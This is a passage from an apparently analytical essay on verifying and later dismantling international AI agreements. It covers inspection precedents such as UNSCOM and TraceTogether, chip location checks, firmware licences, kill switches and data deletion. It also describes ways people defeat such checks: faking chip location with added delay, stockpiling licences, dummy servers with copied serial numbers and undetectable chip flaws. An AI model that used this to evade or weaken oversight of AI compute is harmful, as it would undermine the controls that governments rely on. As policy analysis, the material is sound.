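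The hidden antennas went further. They gathered ordinary military traffic, and nobody told UNSCOM's chairman about them. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. An American official said Washington had not wanted to rely on a multinational body that might change how it worked. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control, but they thought the antennas were unlikely to be discovered. However, UNSCOM's technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission when American spy planes passed overhead, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad reported the signals to Tehran. Britain intercepted the Iranian message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency what was going on.

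Much of this account depends on anonymous officials. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it at first because Iraqi technicians kept taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept information from UNSCOM. Ekéus later accused the United States and other powers of using the inspections for their own ends, and said the Americans had sought information on where Saddam Hussein was hiding, according to The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*.

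Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, so the exposure did not end the inspections, but it did make sending the same body back harder. In March 1999, a panel of experts recommended closer monitoring of Iraq along with new limits on the monitors (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Its report to the UN Security Council proposed that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and buy its own equipment. The panel also recommended that the relationship with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", with governments giving inspectors information but getting none in return, apart from discussion needed to clarify a tip.

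UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, adopted much of this. It paid all its staff itself, whereas governments had paid many of UNSCOM's inspectors. Its staff came from 44 countries, and only 27 of about 270 were American. Even so, Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002) reports that UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told Iraq's foreign minister he could "never guarantee" that nobody had infiltrated the team.

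The one-way rule has a drawback. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, called a complete cut-off shortsighted. If inspectors follow up a tip and find nothing, the government that supplied it needs to know, or it will keep trusting a bad source. The institute wanted controlled sharing of relevant findings, which it distinguished from intelligence missions outside the inspectors' mandate. The distinction is reasonable, but UNSCOM shows that it is hard to maintain when one government supplies the technicians and equipment. In an AI regime, each side would want to take apart the other's sensors before installing them, and to watch whoever came to repair them.

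### Singapore's tracing data

Singapore's TraceTogether contact-tracing data turned out to be open to police use, though nobody had set out to widen its purpose. From mid-2020, several ministers assured the public that the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 contacts. By January 2021, 78 percent of residents were taking part, according to Mothership (2021). On 4 January, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, answered for the home affairs ministry that the Criminal Procedure Code let the police obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether data.

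The next day Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the system, told parliament that the police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation (Malay Mail, 2021). He said he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). In a speech the following month, the opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in the government had corrected Balakrishnan for so many months.

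The ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) describes the bill, which ministers introduced under an urgent procedure and parliament passed within two days. The law overrode the Criminal Procedure Code and limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison. Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the mistake but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021).

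The law gave residents more protection than they had in 2020, but less than ministers had promised. It came only after most of the country had joined TraceTogether. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* warned that people might be less willing to believe the government next time.

An AI treaty could go wrong in the same way. Its negotiators might agree to use the data only for verification, while older domestic laws still let prosecutors, tax officials or intelligence agencies demand it. The treaty would have to require each country to exempt the data from those laws before collection began. Even an exemption would not fully protect the data. German law barred the police from using data from Luca, a check-in app for restaurants and bars, but in late 2021 police in Mainz obtained it anyway to find witnesses to a death.

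### What has worked in arms control

The simplest safeguard is to keep inspectors outside. Scher and colleagues, discussing precedents for the MIRI draft, note that the INF Treaty let American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Smaller vehicles passed freely, and the inspectors could not enter the plant. This arrangement lasted the full 13 years, despite the quarrel over the X-ray machine, because a missile is too large to hide in a small vehicle. A datacenter's size doesn't show whether it is being used for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues think that measuring its power, heat and network traffic from outside would give inspectors some information, but probably not enough to rule such training out.

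Where inspectors have to go inside, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to the substances listed in the convention. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question some other way. The negotiators wrote these rules mainly for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a visit to a suspect site in another. No state has demanded one, so managed access has not faced the kind of dispute it was meant for. Parts of it work in routine visits to chemical factories. Inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode that shows only matches with the relevant chemicals, which keeps a company's other products secret.

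Inspectors also have a duty of confidentiality. IAEA staff who leak can face criminal penalties, according to Scher and colleagues. Confidentiality has been weakest when the findings were politically contentious. In 2020 an OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran often reach news agencies on the day member governments receive them. There has been no comparable public scandal over a chemical company's trade secrets, though a company might never find out that one had leaked.

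Nuclear warheads pose the hardest problem, since a radiation measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead also reveals its design. Engineers have developed information barriers to prevent this, sealed boxes containing a detector and a computer that show only a green or a red light. American and Russian laboratories worked on them with the IAEA from the late 1990s, and British and Norwegian teams later built their own.

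The prototypes have worked in demonstrations, but no treaty has used one to confirm that an object is a warhead. The host has to trust that the box leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged the light. Researchers at Princeton University built one around a type of 1970s processor used in the Apple II computer, because nobody making such a chip back then could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection. New START used a much simpler test in the field. Inspectors could hold a neutron detector next to an object the host had declared non-nuclear and check that the object gave off nothing unusual.

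A box that answers only yes or no can still reveal a great deal if inspectors may choose the questions. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, but 20 well-chosen answers can pick out one possibility among

2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000.

A treaty therefore has to specify what monitors may test for, as well as the form their results may take. This matters particularly for AI because equipment that tests a model for one property can usually test it for others.

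### How far would AI inspectors have to look?

The table ranks what inspectors might collect, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| What inspectors collect | What else it reveals | A rule that would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | Possible military targets, a company's size | Large clusters must be in declared buildings |
| Power use, heat and volume of network traffic | When a company is busy | Certain chips must stay switched off |
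| Total computation in each job | Size and timing of a company's next model | No training run above a set size |
| Training code, training data and saved copies of models | A company's main trade secrets, personal details in the data | No unapproved training methods |
| Staff interviews, messages and work computers | Employees' contacts and opinions | No research into better algorithms |
| Users' prompts and the models' replies | The public's health, politics and business plans | No use of AI for forbidden research |

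The order depends partly on who is worried. Most citizens would care far more about the last row than the first, though a general might disagree. But the rule being verified largely decides how far down the table inspectors must go. If two governments agreed only to declare their large clusters, inspectors could stop at counting chips. The MIRI draft's rules on training would take inspectors to the fourth row from the start. Developers planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit all their code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all their data. One reason is that such runs could use only techniques on an approved list, which inspectors can't check without examining the code.

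A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would not need the list, so human inspectors would have less reason to read code. Machines would still have to process the code, because a good check on the size of a training run involves re-running parts of the run. How intrusive the middle rows are therefore depends on whether a person reads the material or only a sealed computer processes it.

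Inspectors can sometimes avoid examining what chips are computing if the treaty makes a violation physically difficult. Scher and colleagues point out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If the treaty required slow cables, inspectors could check the cables and ignore the data passing through them. Like the gate at Votkinsk, this works only as long as the forbidden thing has a physical signature, and better methods for training over slow connections would remove that signature.

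### Checking what people research

Rules on research require the most intrusive monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for enforcing the kind of ban in the MIRI draft. Verification authorities could interview researchers and government officials, perhaps with polygraphs, although scientists have not shown that these reliably screen people. They could require monitoring software on work computers, or make researchers work in secured rooms without their own phones. Police could run sting operations to find people willing to join a secret project.

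The number of people affected depends on who counts as a risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The MIRI draft cites the International Science and Technology Center as a gentler precedent for tracking where former AI researchers work. From 1994 the center helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, which gave other governments some idea of what the scientists were doing.

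Interviewing people will reveal less as AI takes over more of the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The paper therefore considers running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on every prompt and reply in monitored datacenters. Many AI companies already scan for forbidden uses such as weapons development. Scher thinks that adding AI research to those scans would be fairly easy, but that proving to foreign inspectors that the scans covered everything would be hard. The scans would also have to cover nearly all chips, because running a model takes so few of them.

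Even an accurate classifier would expose many innocent people. Suppose users send a billion prompts a day and one in ten million breaks the rules. A classifier that caught 90 percent of those, and wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 10,000, would raise 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day. Without further screening, human reviewers would read about 1,100 harmless prompts for every real violation. A second automated check could reduce that number, but it wouldn't stop a government from using the same system to find its critics by changing the category it searched for.

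Scher acknowledges that danger, warning that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use some of the measures for political repression and excessive surveillance. The paper favours whistleblowers, who are cheap and hard to turn against the public, and automated checks that involve a human only when necessary. One argument for watching AI systems instead of researchers is that it raises fewer legal and moral objections. That is right if an AI is working by itself inside a company, but much less convincing if it is answering a member of the public, because the prompt belongs to a person.

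### Who would receive the information?

The MIRI draft has conflicting rules on keeping monitoring to one purpose. Inspectors on a challenge visit must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, reports on researchers should keep as much as possible confidential, and the division that collects information must protect commercial and state secrets. But the draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Both countries would then use the material in verification efforts built on their existing intelligence agencies.

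This is nearly the reverse of what the UN panel recommended after the Iraq affair. Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for it, since neither government would stake its security on a summary written by someone else. The Americans who hid antennas in the camera relays also wanted a source that did not depend on an international body. Open sharing might make such deception less tempting, and neither government gains an advantage over the other because both get the same files. Everyone else is worse off, because two foreign intelligence services could receive a French or Indian company's declarations, and a Chinese researcher's interview would go to Beijing as well as Washington.

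If the technical body can't filter the data, any filtering has to happen before the data reaches it. The draft allows for this in places, letting sensitive facilities rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues wrote that provision partly with military and intelligence datacenters in mind. Ordinary companies and their customers would benefit from the same treatment.

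### Designs that reveal less

The confidential checks that Baker and colleagues propose would work like an information barrier for software. A physically secured machine that both sides had examined would check the datacenter's declarations, run the agreed tests and report only the results. Each side would again have to trust that nobody had tampered with the machine.

The parts of such a system are at different stages of development. Some AI chips on sale already include Confidential Computing, though not in a form likely to resist a determined state. For the taps and sensors, engineers still have to find or design suitable devices, work out how to analyse the readings, and build the secured clusters that would run the analysis. Baker and colleagues said in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. A year later, Scher still listed monitoring what chips are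 doing among the measures that needed substantial research.

AI code review is closer to being usable. Scher describes an AI that reads a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and outputs only findings such as the presence of a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. No one has shown how foreign inspectors could be sure that the AI had seen all the code and that the company could not trick it. Methods for proving which data a model was trained on are less mature, though researchers proposed some in 2023.

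None of these designs keeps monitoring to one purpose by itself. A machine that reports only whether a model used forbidden methods could, after an update, report whether it had criticised a government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that the equipment can carry out. States could apply the same principle to the tests by having the machine run only software that both the US and Chinese governments had signed. Each government could then block a new use that it disliked, but the two could still agree on one that harmed their own citizens.

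### Chip location, for export control or a treaty

Checks on where chips are could reach practical use before any of this, because the United States wants them to stop smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten ways of enforcing export controls within about a year. They rate on-site inspection as effective but invasive, and prefer to use a method based on delay as a first line of detection. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which answers with a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals cross optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

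200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The result can suggest which country or region a chip is in, but it does not show what the chip is being used for. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, use unusually fast connections to make it seem somewhat closer, or try to take over one of the servers. Researchers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported advanced chips.

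Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export control could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. Inspectors would inherit tested equipment, experience of how people cheat, and perhaps a registry of chips. For example, American prosecutors have accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of a scheme to fool inspectors with dummy servers that carried copied serial numbers, and treaty inspectors would have to expect the same trick. But a tool designed to enforce American law would need changes before China accepted it. Nvidia runs the servers in its own system, so a treaty would need servers and keys that both sides controlled, and Chinese chipmakers would have to add the same feature. The paper also proposes that owners ship randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within a day or two, but under a treaty the chips would have to go to a neutral office.

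Data could also flow the other way, from a treaty to export enforcement. The MIRI draft would require Chinese datacenters to declare each chip's type and, where available, its serial number, and Washington would receive the list. American officials could use the serial numbers to trace smuggled Nvidia chips to the dealers who sold them. The Institute for Science and International Security regarded this use of treaty data as a benefit in Iraq, where inspectors' findings could help governments prosecute companies that had broken export laws.

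In an AI treaty, using chip declarations as evidence for prosecutions or sanctions would give Chinese owners a strong reason to hide exactly the chips the treaty needed them to declare. The parties could agree not to prosecute or sanction anyone over a chip declared by a certain date. The United States would then be giving up evidence of crimes, and Congress might well refuse. But if the United States kept the right to use the declarations as evidence, it would probably receive less complete ones.

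## Can the monitoring technology be switched off for good?

Inspectors can leave and technicians can disconnect sensors, but a function built into a chip stays there until someone scraps the chip. The parties can agree to stop using it, and in some designs they can also give up the ability to use it, though that is harder to arrange and to prove. Much of this equipment exists only as designs or prototypes, and no AI treaty has ended with any of it in place.

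### Removing four kinds of equipment

Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people and leave no hardware behind. The table compares on-site inspection with three kinds of hardware.

| Method | What removal involves | Who can confirm it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Staff leave and take down cameras and seals | Either side, by walking through the building | Knowledge of the site |
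| Sensors on power and network lines | Technicians unplug meters and rejoin cables | Either side, by checking the cables | The operator's own meters and billing records |
| Devices attached to servers | Technicians disarm the device, then detach it | Both sides for the box, neither fully for its software | The chip, if it survives |
| Functions built into chips | Nobody can take them out | Mainly the manufacturer | Dormant circuits, and the keys that control them |

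Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could visit datacenters, count chips and set up cameras immediately. The inspectors could leave almost as quickly, but moving the chips would have a more lasting effect. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to gather their large clusters into declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues note that this makes chips easier to watch and disable. The chips would still be in those facilities after the cameras were removed, so a government that wanted to seize them would know where to find them.

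Sensors are nearly as easy to remove. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps that engineers could add to existing datacenters, ideally for less than 1 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware. Each tap receives its copy of the traffic through an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light passes into both. Either side can inspect the splitter under a microscope. A technician ends the monitoring by removing the splitter and reconnecting the original cable.

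Some monitoring would still be possible using the operator's own records. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already log chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. Software using such data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody in those tests was systematically trying to disguise it. A government with the legal power to demand the logs could continue some monitoring of its own companies after all foreign sensors were removed.

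Devices attached to servers are harder to remove because they are designed to resist it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the AI chip is used and can enforce rules on it. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Technicians would have to disarm that enclosure before opening it, presumably with help from whoever controlled it.

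The parties could instead leave the device in place and load an empty set of rules. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes a scheme in which they would set and update the rules jointly, and cryptography would ensure that only agreed restrictions took effect. But they could later agree to load new rules in the same way. Ansari recommends a less drastic protection, which shows that someone has opened a device instead of trying to prevent it. Nuclear inspectors' seals work like this. Such a device would be easier to remove at the end, because breaking the seal would not damage the chip.

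Functions built into chips are the hardest to switch off for good. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through each chip, with every block controlling circuitry the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and so would a technician with full permission to remove them.

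Inspecting the chip would not prove that the lock was permanently disabled either. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the flaw. Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states could both trust, and to have each side check the other's results on its own machines.

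Time is another reason to prefer removable equipment. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. A five-year agreement, like the one Finke proposes, would expire before then.

### How a chip licence works

A chip licence is a small signed file that allows one chip to do a limited amount of work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that starts and controls a chip.

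1. When the chip starts, or when its last licence runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's digital signature. Only someone with the regulator's private key can produce the signature, but the chip can check it with a matching public key in its firmware.
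3. It permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the licence twice, and adds the licensed amount to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with each tick of the chip's clock. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The meter measures ticks and has no idea of the date. For a chip that runs at 1.7 billion ticks a second, a 30-day licence would be worth

30 × 86,400 × 1.7×10⁹ ≈ 4.4×10¹⁵ ticks.

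*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue licences valid for a set time or a set number of FLOP.

The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design use a stricter procedure. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner. The block accepts only a licence made for that number. The block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so every restart requires a newly signed licence.

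### The month after the issuer closes

Suppose a datacenter has 10,000 chips under the 2024 design, and the operator loads a 30-day licence into each of them on 1 June. On 15 June the treaty ends and its members dissolve the body that signs the licences. The chips keep running at first, but any chip that restarts loses the rest of its allowance, and nobody can issue a new one. If 1 percent of the chips restart each day, about 1,500 will have stopped by the end of June. On 1 July the meters in the others reach zero. Each chip checks for a licence, finds none, and reports that it needs one.

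These chips are fail-closed, meaning they stop when authorisation ceases. The treaty has ended, but the datacenter can't run until somebody starts signing licences again. Five spare licences would have kept a chip running until 28 November if it never restarted, and for less time if it did. Petrie treats such stockpiles as a way of cheating, and suggests that regulators issue new licences only after owners prove they have used their old ones. At the end of a regime, the same stockpile would give governments time to arrange a replacement.

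If the chips were fail-open, they would keep running on 1 July, without limits. The regime could end without anyone acting, but an owner could escape it early by blocking the licence messages. A chip that ran until it received a signed order to stop would have a similar weakness. Petrie argues that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

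*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a compromise, which is to let a chip with an expired licence run at reduced capacity. The 5,000 H100s from the earlier examples can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. At a tenth of their speed they would need 58 days, and at a hundredth about 19 months. A hospital that relied on the chips might manage at a tenth of the speed for a while, but a violator might also be willing to wait 58 days.

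Whether a regime needs fail-closed chips depends on whom it is meant to stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that when all the chips are in controlled buildings, the operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. A central power switch is much easier to retire than a lock in every chip, but it doesn't work against smuggled chips or a government that expels the inspectors and keeps the power on.

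Fail-closed chips would stop in both cases unless someone broke the lock, and a government would have the best chance of doing that. Petrie's 2025 design is meant mainly to resist a secret private project with about $1 billion. Petrie treats a state with its own chip designers and factories as a harder case.

### Can a locked chip be released for good?

The simplest way to end the licence checks permanently is to issue a final licence that never expires. Under the 2024 design, a very large licence would not be enough, because the chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. But the chip's manufacturer could sign new firmware that does not require a licence. The treaty body would not have to act, because the licence check is part of the firmware and the manufacturer controls which firmware the chip accepts. For the same reason, the manufacturer could later offer an update that restores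 the check, though owners might refuse to install it.

Nvidia has removed a chip restriction through a software update, though only on its own products and without a foreign rival watching. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A few weeks after the first of these chips went on sale, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit in a test version of its software. After Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, Nvidia deliberately removed the limit in its next major update for the chips. The restriction was easy to remove because the reason for it had gone and it was not built into the silicon.

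Firmware can't release the security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design, because the public key and the licence check are part of the circuit. Designers could give each block a one-way fuse that a final signed message would burn, leaving the block permanently open. The fuse would not need a clock, but it would need strong protection, since anyone who could burn it without the signed message would have an unrestricted chip. Petrie notes that burning the fuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, which adds another part for attackers to interfere with.

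#### An expiry date in the hardware

A chip could also store the date on which its lock opens. It would then need a clock that kept time for years without power and that the owner couldn't move forward. If the chip got the current date from a trusted server instead, somebody would have to keep running the server.

Counting licences would avoid the need for a clock. A chip that burned one fuse for each monthly licence could unlock permanently after 120 licences, or about ten years. Petrie's 2025 paper describes a block that records each licence this way, with 2,000 fuses for five years of daily use. But once its fuses ran out, that block could not record another licence, so the chip would probably stop working instead of unlocking.

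Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years in service, so most of those sold at the start of a ten-year regime would be scrap by the end of it. A distant expiry date may therefore be irrelevant for most older chips, but chips from the regime's final years would still be a problem.

#### Destroying or publishing the keys

Negotiators could split the signing key among several parties, who would destroy their shares when the regime ends. This would work well with fail-open chips, which run until they receive a signed order to stop, because nobody could ever give that order. But fail-closed chips need new licences to keep running, and without the key nobody could issue them, so every chip would stop. Petrie lists the destruction of all the keys as an attack and recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

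Those backups would make it hard to prove that a key had gone, but splitting the key helps. If *k* of *n* parties must sign, signing becomes impossible once

n − k + 1

of them have destroyed their shares. When all three of three parties must sign, one is enough. Each government could then guarantee the ending by destroying its own share, without having to trust the others. This assumes that nobody copied its share earlier and that no complete key ever existed in one place. If any two of three could sign, two would have to destroy their shares.

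For fail-closed chips, the parties should instead publish the private key. Petrie warns that a thief with the key could generate unlimited licences and bypass the lock completely. Publishing it would give every chip owner the same ability. The locks would still require signatures, but a small program in each datacenter could supply them. This method needs neither a secure clock nor tamper resistance, and anyone can check that the published key works by signing a licence and trying it on a chip.

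Publication can't be undone, and it would free smuggled chips along with legal ones. At least *k* parties would have to cooperate, so under a three-of-three rule one government could keep the locks in force by refusing. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips in case a key is stolen. The parties could then release the oldest and weakest chips first and wait a year before releasing the next batch. If the chips also contained blocks with individual secret codes, which Petrie suggests for extra security, those codes would have to be published too.

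The last remedy is to replace the chips. This requires no assumptions about clocks or keys, but it would cost about $600 billion, given Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and the $30,000 price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. Waiting for the old chips to wear out would be far cheaper, but somebody would have to keep signing licences until the last one stopped working.

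### Proposals for a global switch

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found kill switches in four, firmware licences in three and on-site inspectors in seven.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, described one of the best-known versions in *d/acc* (2025). His first choice for regulating AI is legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give humanity more time to prepare. New industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

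The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's hardware running while stopping another's. Buterin sees this as protection against exemptions for armies. He would exclude consumer hardware, and thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to it.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. But the limit of one or two years applies to the pause and not to the switch. The hardware would need its three signatures in every ordinary week as well, for as long as anyone used it. Missed weeks are a serious risk. If each body had a 99.9 percent chance of signing on time in any given week, the chance that all three would manage it for a whole year would be

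0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 86 percent.

In about one year out of seven, the world's industrial AI hardware would stop by accident, unless the designers allowed a period of grace.

Shared signatures could make the scheme easier to end. The three bodies could sign ten years of weekly approvals, publish all 520 sets and close. But the hardware would need a secure clock to track the weeks, or an owner could reuse an old approval or use a future one early. Petrie's random numbers solve that problem without a clock, but the bodies can't sign for a number before a chip generates it. A designer therefore has to choose between a secure clock and an issuer that stays open.

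Scher and colleagues mention two mechanisms that could discourage countries from leaving their proposed treaty. American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut off the other's clusters. Alternatively, every new AI chip could contain a lock that needed a continually renewed licence from several parties, who would stop renewing it if the chip's country withdrew. If the treaty collapsed, the kill switches would probably fail open, so the chips would keep running, but each government could still permanently shut off the other's clusters. The licensing system would probably fail closed, so each government would need its rival's approval to keep its own datacenters running.

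The draft's article on withdrawal includes neither switch. However, the article on monitoring chip use lists "remote deactivation capabilities" among the methods inspectors may adopt, for cases where they can't verify compliance. The article on duration does not provide for unlocking anything.

### Objections from Nvidia and China, and bills in Congress

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control, and that hackers and hostile governments would look for ways to use it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, part of an American plan in the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted phone calls, which failed after a researcher found a weakness in the chip. Reber distinguished such switches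 from software that the owner can turn off, such as tools for finding or wiping a lost phone.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, because foreign customers will not want chips that Washington can disable. The security argument is still sound, since anyone who stole the signing keys or found a way to trigger the lock could hold the world's datacenters to ransom. It is weaker against a lock added through firmware, because Nvidia already decides what firmware its chips will run, and much of the power Reber warns about therefore exists without a kill switch.

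China's government has raised a similar objection. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. The regulator published no technical evidence, but Nvidia could not have fully disproved the charge, for the reasons Cankaya gives. Americans would have the same doubts about a lock in a Chinese chip.

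Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill that worried Beijing, in May 2025. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported advanced chips, and a year to study whether to add other security functions. Representative Bill Foster, who backed the House version, told Reuters that he also wanted chips to be prevented from starting if they lacked a proper export licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, but tracking requirements were still proposals in the Senate in November.

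A location check would be fairly easy to end. If the servers stop sending messages, the chip has nothing to answer and keeps running. But the chip keeps the private key that identifies it, so new servers could restart the checks. Scher and Thiergart see theft of that key as the main security problem, because a thief could use it to fake the chip's location. The parties could make the checks worthless by releasing the keys, but each chip has its own, and the designers will have tried to make it impossible to extract. A licence requirement like the one Foster wanted would be much harder to end because it is fail-closed, meaning the chip won't start without a licence.

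### Deleting the data

Inspectors can confirm that a device has been removed because it is a single object with a serial number. If a treaty body installed 4,000 sensors and removes 4,000, none are left. The deletion of a file is harder to confirm, because copies can be kept in any number of places and copying leaves the original unchanged. A government can show that it has wiped one disk, but nobody can search every other disk it owns.

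A verifier can confirm that a particular disk has been erased. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described a method for small devices. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device must return a result that it can compute only if it has stored all of that data, which leaves no room for old data. The method cannot rule out copies made before the erasure. Encrypting the records and destroying the key has the same limit, because somebody may have copied the key.

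The best protection is to let very little data leave the datacenter. In Cankaya's system, the taps send out only hashes, which are short fingerprints from which nobody can feasibly work out the original data. The operator keeps the full record inside. If the inspectors later ask about a random sample, the operator feeds that part of the record into a sealed checking system in the same building. The system compares it with the hashes and reports only whether the work was allowed.

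Keeping the sensitive records with the operator and giving the other government only their hashes largely solves the problem of deletion, because the side that holds the data also wants it gone. During the regime, an operator that deleted a record too early would fail the next check. Once the regime ended, it could delete everything, and only the hashes would remain. A spy who had stolen a file could still compare it with the stored hash to confirm that it was genuine.

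The parties would still have to agree on a date for the last check. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheater can't foresee which tricks that software will detect. This is a good reason to keep the records for years after monitoring ends, though an operator would have an equally good reason to delete them immediately.

Hashes can't replace all the data, because inspectors would need to read the lists of chips and their locations. Under the MIRI draft, both the American and Chinese governments would hold copies of those lists. Each would have to trust the other to delete them, though the lists would become less useful as owners moved and replaced their chips. Inspectors might also use the data they collected to train software that recognises forbidden work. If they deleted the data but kept the software, they would keep much of what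 they had learned.

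## What would a regime designed to end look like?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the largest AI training runs for six years and to check each other's compliance at declared datacenters. No government has proposed this agreement. It is invented for illustration, as are its numbers unless a source is cited.

The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Operators must declare any site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At the earlier rate of 4×10¹⁴ FLOP a second for each H100, an undeclared site of that size would need

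10²⁷ ÷ (10⁴ × 4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10⁸ seconds,

or nearly eight years, to exceed the limit. The agreement would have expired by then.

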